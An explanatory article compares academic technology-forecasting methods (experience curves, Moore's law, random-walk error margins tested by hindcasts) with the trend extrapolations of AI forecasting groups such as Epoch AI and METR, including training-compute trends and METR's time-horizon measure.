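# How AI forecasting groups relate to academic research on technology forecasting

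## Two research communities that forecast technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques will be able to do, what they will cost and how quickly people will adopt them. The National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), also included predicting what will be invented and when. Governments use forecasts to plan, and companies use them to guess what they or their competitors will be able to build.

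In academic technology forecasting, university researchers predict the cost, performance or spread of technologies and test such predictions against records. They have done this for decades. Since about 2015, a handful of small organisations, most of them outside universities, have specialised in forecasting artificial intelligence. These AI forecasting groups publish quantitative forecasts of AI progress, and at least one of them has had a reader in the White House. The two communities work on neighbouring problems, which raises the questions of how far they share methods, data, readers and standards, and whether this affects the quality of their forecasts.

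### The academic tradition

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a paper on what determines the cost of aeroplanes. He found that the cost of each aeroplane fell predictably as the factory built more of them. A manufacturer who knew the size of an order could therefore estimate early what the last aeroplane in it would cost.

Technology forecasting began as an organised discipline in the military. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces, which surveyed wartime advances in technology and suggested further research. The National Research Council considers the report arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose tasks included forecasting for the Air Force, followed a few years later.

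RAND's researchers distrusted committees because one forceful member can sway the others, discussion wanders, and people tend to conform when they meet in person. Their remedy was the Delphi method, in which the experts need never meet. An organiser sends each expert a questionnaire asking for a forecast and an argument to support it, then summarises the answers, usually as a median, and sends the summary back without names. The experts may then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the organiser reaches a limit fixed in advance. In a 1964 RAND study, participants listed scientific breakthroughs that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Critics have long complained that the method's pull towards consensus can suppress a valuable minority view.

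Companies took up technology forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. The field also gained a journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, which *On the Future of Technological Forecasting* (Coates, Farooque and colleagues, 2001) dates to 1969. Accuracy was not always the main concern. As late as 2010, the National Research Council argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision, and that nobody can know in advance whether it is accurate.

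A newer strand of academic work addresses that last problem. Its researchers collect long records of cost and performance for many technologies and ask how wrong forecasts from such records usually are. Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published studies of this kind with Heebyung Koh, on information technology in 2006 and on energy technology in 2008. Another centre was the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which specialises in complex systems and where Béla Nagy and the physicist Doyne Farmer worked. In 2013 they and Jessika Trancik of MIT published a statistical comparison of rules for predicting technological progress.

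Farmer later moved to Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), where he works with the economist François Lafond. For *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost data on 53 technologies and ran hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data up to some past date and then compared with what followed. Researchers can use the typical error across many hindcasts to estimate the margin of error for a new forecast. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the Oxford group's work on such methods.

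This group has recently begun to study AI. Farmer leads an Oxford programme on forecasting technological change, which, according to INET Oxford, covers both the energy transition and the spread and performance of AI. The programme will publish its data on the public website Our World in Data.

### Curves and trends

A performance curve is a record of one technology's cost or performance over time or against experience. One example is the price of a 40-inch television, recorded every Christmas for twenty years.

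An experience curve, or Wright's law, is a hypothesis about the shape of such a record. It holds that unit cost falls by a fixed fraction, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. If a joiner has a learning rate of 20 per cent and the hundredth chair costs £50 to make, the two-hundredth costs £40 and the four-hundredth £32. Each further 20 per cent reduction takes twice as many additional chairs as the one before. Costs fall only as more chairs are made, so they would stay the same if the joiner shut the workshop for a year.

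A quantity that follows an exponential trend changes by the same percentage each year. Savings at a fixed 7 per cent annual interest, for example, double about every ten years, whatever the balance. The classic example in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The generalised form of Moore's law is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, exponentially with time. Farmer and Lafond report that the costs of many technologies tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ considerably between technologies.

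Wright's law relates a technology's cost to cumulative production, while Moore's law relates it to time, but their forecasts can be hard to tell apart. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) tests experience curves, which are based on Wright's law, on 51 products and technologies and explains why they often give much the same answer as a simple exponential trend over time. Roughly, if production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a steady percentage fall over time.

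Either way, the forecaster assumes that the pattern will last. But growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve that will later level off, and the forecaster cannot tell which it is from the early data. Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting*, a short introduction on a website for AI safety researchers, includes the same warning.

### The AI forecasting groups

AI Impacts is the oldest of the six most important groups. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, and it is housed within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff study when human-level AI will arrive, how much warning people will get and how it would affect the economy. They publish mainly on their own website, wiki and blog. Their best-known work is a survey of AI researchers, "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", which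 Grace discussed in the podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021). According to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, three funders had given the project only a little over $700,000 in total by July 2022.

Epoch AI is far larger. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and became an organisation in April 2022 after a successful paper on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In its *2022 impact report*, the staff described themselves as a group forecasting transformative AI. They now prefer "data-first research nonprofit". Their main products are public databases of models, chips and data centres, and tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics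 problems. They still publish forecasts regularly.

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until recently. *Our funding* lists grants from it totaling about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million from October 2026. Epoch AI also does work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses all this and insists on editorial independence.

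METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is funded by donations from foundations and individuals. It takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and it became independent in December 2023. METR is only partly a forecasting group, because its staff mostly measure what AI systems can do now. It is included here because other forecasters use its measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR plots time horizons against the models' release dates, and other forecasters extrapolate the trend. METR's fundraising page, *Why donate?*, fairly describes the group's research as "now central" to forecasts of when AI will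 transform the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute came to AI from the study of forecasting. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades measuring how well people predict events. The institute launched in late 2022, just after a tournament in which more than 200 specialists and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century. It mainly produces panels of this sort. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reproduces a record of $6.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a separate grant of $1,071,000 for a standing panel of AI experts.

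Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 after a public falling-out, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts, and founded the AI Futures Project that October. Its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks to humanity, and one large individual donor. The AI Futures Project maintains a quantitative model of AI progress but is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of how the next few years might go. Vice President JD Vance read it, Axios reported in *First look* (2026). In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed slowing AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not arrive until 2040. Epoch AI, by contrast, makes no policy recommendations.

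The last of the six, Forethought, is based in Oxford but is not part of the university. Four people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson, started it in mid-2024 with money from two rich donors. It mostly publishes long essays on what happens once AI can do the work of human researchers. Its central forecast, given in *About us*, is a century's worth of technological progress in a matter of years. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 full-time staff.

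Earlier technology forecasters would have recognized all of these approaches. The National Research Council sorted forecasting methods into four families: expert judgment, trend extrapolation, models, and scenarios and simulations. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute collect judgments, Epoch AI and METR supply trends, and the AI Futures Project builds models and writes scenarios.

The six organisations are separate, but they draw on a small pool of people and funders. Christiano co-founded AI Impacts and founded the centre where METR began. Past contributors to AI Impacts include Kokotajlo, Zach Stein-Perlman (now at Forethought) and Tegan McCaslin (a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's first team). Jean-Stanislas Denain was writing for Epoch AI in July 2026 and is now on METR's staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported four of the six groups, directly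 or by recommending them to donors. Coefficient Giving has funded three and recommends a fourth, Forethought, to other donors. Agreement between two of these groups about the future is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Where the two communities differ

Academic forecasters hold university posts and usually publish in journals. Staff at the AI groups depend on a few donors and write for people who may act on a forecast soon. AI Impacts says it writes for AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. Forethought lists similar readers, including AI companies and think tanks. The two readerships overlap, though, because the academics at INET Oxford also want their new programme to guide governments, investors and businesses.

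The two communities differ more clearly in pace. Farmer and Lafond posted *How predictable is technological progress?* as a preprint (a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it) in February 2015, revised it that November and published it in the journal *Research Policy* in April 2016. Between mid-April and the end of July 2026, Epoch AI's staff published eight reports and newsletters under the heading *The future of AI*. These dates exaggerate the difference, because a newsletter takes much less work than a journal article and the preprint was free to read during the fourteen months before journal publication. But Epoch AI works quickly on purpose. It lists "Time is our scarcest resource" among its commitments, and its staff think their subject is moving too fast for slower work.

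The most important difference between the two communities is probably the kind of question they ask. Academic forecasters typically ask what an existing product will cost, such as a solar panel in ten years, and answer by extending the record of its past prices. The AI groups ask some questions of this kind, for example about training compute, but their most prominent ones concern abilities that no machine yet has. At its launch, Forethought thought it most likely that AI would do most of the work of AI research within two to eight years. Because there is no past record of that event to extend, a forecaster has to choose something measurable, such as compute or the time horizon, and then argue that a certain value of it would amount to the new ability. Hindcasts on the prices of 53 technologies can show how far a price forecast is likely to stray, but they give no estimate of the error in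 equating that value with the ability.

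## Forecasting from records of cost and performance

To forecast a technology's cost, an academic forecaster collects its yearly costs, adjusts them for inflation, fits a formula to them and extends it into the future. This is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. It is harder to estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be, and most of the academic work since 2013 has focused on that. Researchers run thousands of hindcasts on dozens of technologies and check whether the errors are as large as their theory predicts.

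### The two laws as formulas

Under Wright's law,

cost = a·x⁻ᵇ

where x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. The joiner's learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

Generalised Moore's law has time in place of production:

cost = a·e⁻ᵐᵗ

Here t is the number of years since the record began, a is the cost in the starting year and m is the rate of improvement. With m = 0.10, cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year.

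Forecasters nearly always work with the logarithm of cost, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. Doubling a cost adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm and halving it subtracts 0.69, whatever the starting cost. On this scale, Moore's law is a straight line when plotted against time, and Wright's law is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of cumulative production.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws can be the same law. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = A·eᵍᵗ. Putting this into Wright's law gives

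cost = a·(A·eᵍᵗ)⁻ᵇ = (a·A⁻ᵇ)·e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ

The part in brackets is constant, so the equation reduces to Moore's law with m = b·g. Solar panels fit this closely. From about forty years of data, Lafond and colleagues estimated b at 0.380 and g at 0.318, which multiply to 0.121. The rate of improvement they measured directly was also 0.121.

While production grows at a steady rate, a forecaster therefore cannot tell which law holds, however much cost data is available. Telling the laws apart would require data from a technology whose production speeds up, slows down or stops.

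### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Several other formulas were in use by 2013, but nobody had compared them rigorously on a large set of technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six of them on 62 records, each 10 to 39 years long, covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products such as beer. They used every record they could find that gave both cost (or price) and production for at least ten consecutive years, in a unit whose meaning had not changed.

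For each technology, they ran hindcasts from successive past years, each time fitting the formulas to all the earlier data and forecasting the cost in every later year on record.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright's law |
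| Generalised Moore's law | Time | Slightly worse than Wright's law, mainly at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it |

Both formulas with two explanatory variables did poorly. Extra variables make it easier to fit a short record, including chance variations that do not recur. Goddard's formula, in which cost depends only on the scale of current production, did well enough to suggest that economies of scale account for much of the predictability. Its poor short-range forecasts suggest that accumulated experience also contributes.

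Nagy and colleagues compared errors at different horizons by taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost, ignoring its sign and taking the square root. This quantity grew nearly linearly with the horizon, starting at between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the formula, and rising by about 0.025 for each further year. A typical forecast was therefore off by roughly 10 per cent after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

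Wright's law outperformed Moore's law, but the difference was only on the borderline of statistical significance. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between formulas, so forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Sahal's identity explains why the two laws performed almost equally well. When the team estimated b, m and g separately for each technology, b was close to m/g almost everywhere, because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. The team acknowledged that its data contained too few exceptions to determine which law is right.

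### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues forecast from a fitted trend line, which causes trouble when the latest cost is not on the line. One of their records of solar prices ended in 2009, after prices had risen for several years, so their forecast for the following year began with a sudden drop back to the long-run trend.

Farmer and Lafond began instead from the latest cost. In their model,

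log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

where μ is the average yearly change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Around a trend line, shocks fade: after an expensive year, cost goes back to the line. In a random walk they are permanent. If dearer materials push up the price of a solar panel by 15 per cent, later improvements start from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that this model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

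The forecaster takes the average yearly change in cost over the last m years and projects it forward from the latest cost. This average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs in between cancel out.

The model is attractive mainly because forecasters can work out its likely error with a little algebra. Let K be the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of the shocks) and τ the forecast horizon in years. A K of 0.15 means that the yearly change typically differs from its average by about 15 per cent. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

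- **Noise.** Between now and the target date there will be τ new shocks, which nobody can foresee. The variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute a variance of τK².
- **Estimated trend.** The forecaster does not know μ and has to estimate it from m noisy yearly changes. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large, which makes τ²K²/m.

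Past shocks cause the mistake in the trend and future shocks cause the noise. Since the two sets of shocks are independent, their variances add:

variance of the error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

Noise causes most of the forecast error at short horizons, and error in the estimated trend causes most of it at long ones. The two contribute equally when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m.

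For a technology with K = 0.15, 20 years of data and a horizon of 10 years, the bracket comes to 10 + 100/20 = 15, and noise accounts for two thirds of it. The variance is 0.0225 × 15 = 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.58. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.14 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3. If the technology costs $1 today and its cost has been falling by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, the central forecast is 37 cents and the range runs from 12 cents to $1.15. The upper end is above today's cost, so even after two decades of steady improvement, the forecaster cannot quite rule out that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now.

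The table gives the same calculation for other cases, still with K = 0.15. Each entry is the factor by which the 95 per cent range extends above and below the central forecast.

| Years of data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 19 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

A longer record hardly helps next year's forecast, but it makes an enormous difference to a forecast for twenty years ahead.

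These ranges are too narrow for very short records, because the forecaster also has to estimate K. Farmer and Lafond showed that estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of years of data. With 20 years of data, the increase is only 12 per cent. With five years, the expected squared error doubles, and with three or fewer the formula does not apply.

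### Testing the margin of error

A single technology's record of 15 or 20 years is too short to show whether the formula is right. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled thousands of forecast errors from dozens of unrelated products into a single test. They divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is correct, the rescaled errors should all follow one known distribution, whether they come from a three-year forecast for beer or a fifteen-year forecast for transistors.

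They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the hindcasts used only five yearly changes in cost, since a short window leaves more later years to forecast. Forecasting up to 20 years ahead produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of one better-than-average year to follow another. Some of the autocorrelation may arise because statisticians average prices over a year, which creates autocorrelation even where the underlying price has none. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that a fraction θ of each year's random disturbance carries over into the next year. Over long horizons, with plenty of data, this multiplies the variance of the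 error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

Averaging the estimates of θ for individual technologies gave 0.25, but the model reproduced the observed errors only with a θ of 0.63. To see which value was plausible, they simulated 10,000 artificial copies of their data and ran the same hindcasts on each. The distribution of real errors was consistent with 0.63 but not with 0.25, and even less with no autocorrelation.

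This is good evidence, though weaker than it looks. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so the match in average size is not evidence. It is more impressive that one number fitted the errors at nearly all of the twenty horizons, as well as their overall distribution. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is still a concern. Farmer and Lafond point out that short records give poor estimates of θ. The higher value may also reflect something else that enlarges real errors, such as changes in the underlying trend.

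A forecaster should use the wider margin. With θ = 0.63, the 95 per cent range in the worked example grows from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of about 4.6.

Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used longer windows of past data, at least up to 16 years, the longest the data allowed them to test properly. Older data would have made the forecasts worse if rates of improvement often changed. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so their forecasts had wider margins of error. Volatility rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement. The cost of sequencing DNA, for example, fell at a rate of 0.84 a year with a volatility of 0.83, more than five times the volatility of solar panels.

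At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to check this.

A forecast published in advance is a stronger test than a hindcast, which uses data the researchers already have. Farmer and Lafond published one for solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. They gave a probability of about 5 per cent that modules would cost at least that much in 2030. Their central forecast for 2023 works out at about 30 cents in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual 2023 cost at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, slightly below the forecast and well within its margin of error.

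Much more elaborate models did worse on solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections from large simulations of the economy and climate. The average projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Modellers do not intend such projections as forecasts, but climate policy draws on them. Solar power is one of the most successful technologies, however, so a method that extends past improvement was bound to look good on it.

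### Margins of error for experience curves

Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. Of the 53 technologies they dropped DNA sequencing, for which they had no production figures, and electric cookers, whose production had not grown. For the remaining 51, the error formula becomes

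variance of the error ≈ σ²(τ + (τ²/m)·F)

where σ is the volatility left over once production has been taken into account. The factor F equals r₂²/(r₁² + s²), in which r₁ is the average past growth rate of cumulative production, r₂ is its future growth rate and s² is the variance of past growth.

If production has grown steadily and continues at the same pace, F is 1 and the formula is the same as the one for Moore's law, which extends Sahal's identity to include noise. If past growth was erratic, F is smaller, because the forecaster has seen how cost responds to both fast and slow growth and can estimate b more precisely. If production grows twice as fast as before, F is four times as large, because the forecast depends more heavily on an uncertain b.

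Wright's law would therefore have its best chance of outperforming Moore's law if cumulative production grew erratically, but such growth is rare because one bad year has little effect on a running total. Lafond and colleagues showed that if production grows at about 10 per cent a year, the growth of cumulative production has about a twentieth of the variance of production growth.

When either Wright's law or Moore's law gave a forecast that was much too low in the hindcasts, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. For solar modules, the remaining volatility was 0.145 with Wright's law and 0.153 with Moore's law, and the central forecasts were almost identical.

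Even this small lead overstates how well Wright's law predicts the cost in a given year, because in every hindcast Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. They concluded that if production keeps growing exponentially, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate. Wright's law is more useful to a government deciding how many solar panels to subsidise, provided that production causes costs to fall, which the correlation alone cannot establish.

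Other researchers have found larger differences, but in opposite directions. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which experience curves were far better than time trends. They also cite 2016 work by Magee and others, who measured experience by the number of patents each year. Costs had fallen exponentially even in fields where patenting had not grown exponentially, which favours Moore's law.

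Fitting an experience curve also requires a figure for production before the record began, which is often missing. Lafond and colleagues estimated it by assuming that production had always grown at its later average rate. This can give strange results for a slow-growing product. Their estimate of b for American milk was 2.59, which implies an 83 per cent improvement with each doubling of cumulative production, although one doubling would take about a century at the growth rate in the data.

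The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more once growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Growth has to slow before then, and under Wright's law costs would then fall more slowly too. Their central forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible rates of deployment. The difference is still small compared with the margin of error of either forecast, and they consider the choice between the laws an open question.

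Anyone who uses Wright's law in these conditions also needs a production forecast, which adds its own uncertainty. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), found that the usual ways of fitting an S-shaped curve underestimate the level at which growth will stop, sometimes even when the technology has already reached 30 per cent of that level. A method based on 120 past cases of growth corrects for some of this. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses it to forecast, with 90 per cent probability, that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. The top of that range is sixteen times the bottom, or four doublings. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, a learning rate of 23 per cent would turn those four doublings into a nearly threefold difference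 in cost, before adding any error from the experience curve itself.

### Limits of the method

The most serious weakness is the choice of technologies. Researchers collected these records because they were available, often from earlier publications on experience curves, and people seldom publish an experience curve for a product that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a strong sample bias. The good hindcasts describe technologies that have improved exponentially. Way and colleagues think that only a select group has done so, and that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation.

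Farmer and Lafond further narrowed the sample by removing 13 technologies without significant improvement, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it gave the hindcasts some benefit of hindsight, because the test for improvement used each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would pass. When Farmer and Lafond repeatedly discarded a random half of the 53, the results barely changed, but that check cannot reveal a bias common to all of them. The margin of error is best read as the range in which a technology's cost should lie if the technology stays in the improving group. It does not account for the chance that the technology leaves the group or never belonged to it.

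Researchers also choose what to measure after the event. Nagy and colleagues required a unit that had kept its meaning throughout the record, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a tonne of aluminium. An engineer at the time might have tracked a computer's speed, storage, size or price, and could not have known which would give a smooth curve or still matter to buyers decades later. Even the units that survived are imperfect, since a television today is a much better product than one from 1960. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner units would improve the forecasts, and that their results therefore understate what is possible. They are probably right about random measurement errors, but better units would not remove the advantage of picking the measure afterwards.

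Finally, the model does not represent structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend. The cost of building coal-fired power stations, for example, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Such breaks occur in the 53 records and enlarge the hindcast errors, so the pooled margin includes some allowance for them. But because this allowance is an average, it does not show when a particular trend is about to end, and it will be too small for a technology unusually prone to breaks.

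Splitting the total cost into parts helps in forecasting the cost of wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer separate the cost of wind farms into turbines, which have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, and everything else, such as installation and permits, which has not become cheaper. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up a growing share of the total, so the overall decline slows. They forecast $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35, whereas a single exponential fitted to the total would eventually fall below that floor.

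In 2022 Farmer, Way and their co-authors wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence for the minimum costs, or floors, that energy modellers build into their simulations, and showed that solar prices had repeatedly fallen below them. This is compatible with the wind floor, which is based on nearly three decades of flat installation costs rather than assumed. But the wind floor is still an extrapolation, and would disappear if somebody found a cheaper way to install turbines.

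## How AI groups extrapolate trends

AI forecasting groups extend trends much as Farmer and Lafond do, by assuming that a quantity will keep growing at its past rate. Other forecasters rely most on Epoch AI's trend for training compute and METR's trend for the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. But Farmer and Lafond tested their margins of error on thousands of past forecasts, whereas the AI groups' margins mostly describe how well they have measured the past.

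### Training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that training compute had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and four co-authors covered a longer period in their 2022 paper *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which led to Epoch AI's founding. It includes 123 milestone systems, the earliest from the 1950s. A system could qualify if, for example, other researchers had cited it heavily or it clearly advanced the state of the art, so the trend describes prominent models and may not hold for typical ones.

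The team fitted straight lines of the form

log₁₀ compute = α + β × publication date

When dates are measured in years, compute grows by a factor of 10^β a year. For example, a β of 0.65 means about 4.5-fold growth a year.

No single trend line fit the whole record, so the team divided it. Before 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as Moore's law. It then doubled roughly every six months as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, companies also built very large models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute for these models doubled more slowly, about every ten months. These trends describe the past well, but the team could see the breaks between them only afterwards, and a forecaster in 2009 would have extended the 20-month trend.

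The 3.4-month doubling time shows how far off such a line can be. At that rate, compute grows about 11.5 times a year, or 200,000 times over five years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts growth since 2010 at four to five times a year, or between 1,000 and 3,100 times over five years. If compute grew at that long-run rate after 2018, a forecast that extended the OpenAI line to 2023 would have been too high by a factor of at least 65.

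Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the long-run growth rate of training compute. It forecasts that by 2030 the largest models will use about 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models at the time of writing. Fourfold growth each year for five years gives a factor of 1,024, so this forecast is at the cautious end of the range.

Epoch AI goes beyond extending the trend by also examining whether money, chips, data and electricity could keep up. A cluster of chips for training such a model would cost around $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. Epoch AI finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, but says the pace could change if investors' mood or regulation shifts, if chips or power run short, or if AI takes over much of AI research.

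The supply of chips leaves less room for training runs to grow than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch estimates that total installed computing capacity will grow by a factor of 2.3 a year and that one leading training run occupies about 2.5 per cent of it, so the compute per run can grow faster than the total for a while. But if the compute per run grows fourfold a year, that share will reach 40 per cent after five years, and if it grows fivefold, the share will pass 100 per cent. Longer runs would help, since the same chips can do more computation over more months, but fivefold growth, the upper end of the trend, cannot last much beyond 2030.

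The range of four to five times a year describes past growth and is not a margin of error for 2030. An Oxford-style margin of error would also allow for a change in the growth rate, like the one around 2010. Epoch AI addresses that risk by discussing what might cause such a change.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Manufacturers routinely record their costs, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what AI can do, so METR had to build one. Its 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest was to pick out a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest was to speed up a program for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of 30, which takes a person about eight hours. A computer scored every attempt.

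To find out how long the tasks take, METR timed skilled people, most of them contractors with about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable successful attempt.

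Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. From its results METR estimated how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, using an S-shaped curve called a logistic:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, it is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes and a β of about 1. Its chance of success was therefore about 80 per cent on a 15-minute task and 20 per cent on a four-hour one.

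A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of a given length can be more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

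Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for about a dozen leading models since 2019 and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months.

Kwa and colleagues gave their estimate a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249 days, which they calculated with a bootstrap, a method in which researchers repeatedly draw an artificial data set at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and redo the whole calculation. They drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and did this 10,000 times. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR chose and on luck in individual attempts.

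### What the intervals leave out

The bootstrap takes as given the human times, the shape of the success curve, the list of models and the straight-line trend. Kwa and colleagues ran a wider analysis that also varied the models, the human times and some statistical settings. It estimated with 80 per cent confidence that a one-month horizon (167 working hours) would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that this range left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and from doubt about whether the results apply to real work.

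Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model includes future shocks in its margin of error, but METR's published interval does not allow for them. In the model, these shocks account for nearly 80 per cent of the variance when a six-year record is used to forecast 20 months ahead.

The level of the horizon is uncertain too. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical setting that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR then listed other weak points, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added that METR leaves out failed human attempts. This omission matters because only about half of the human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded.

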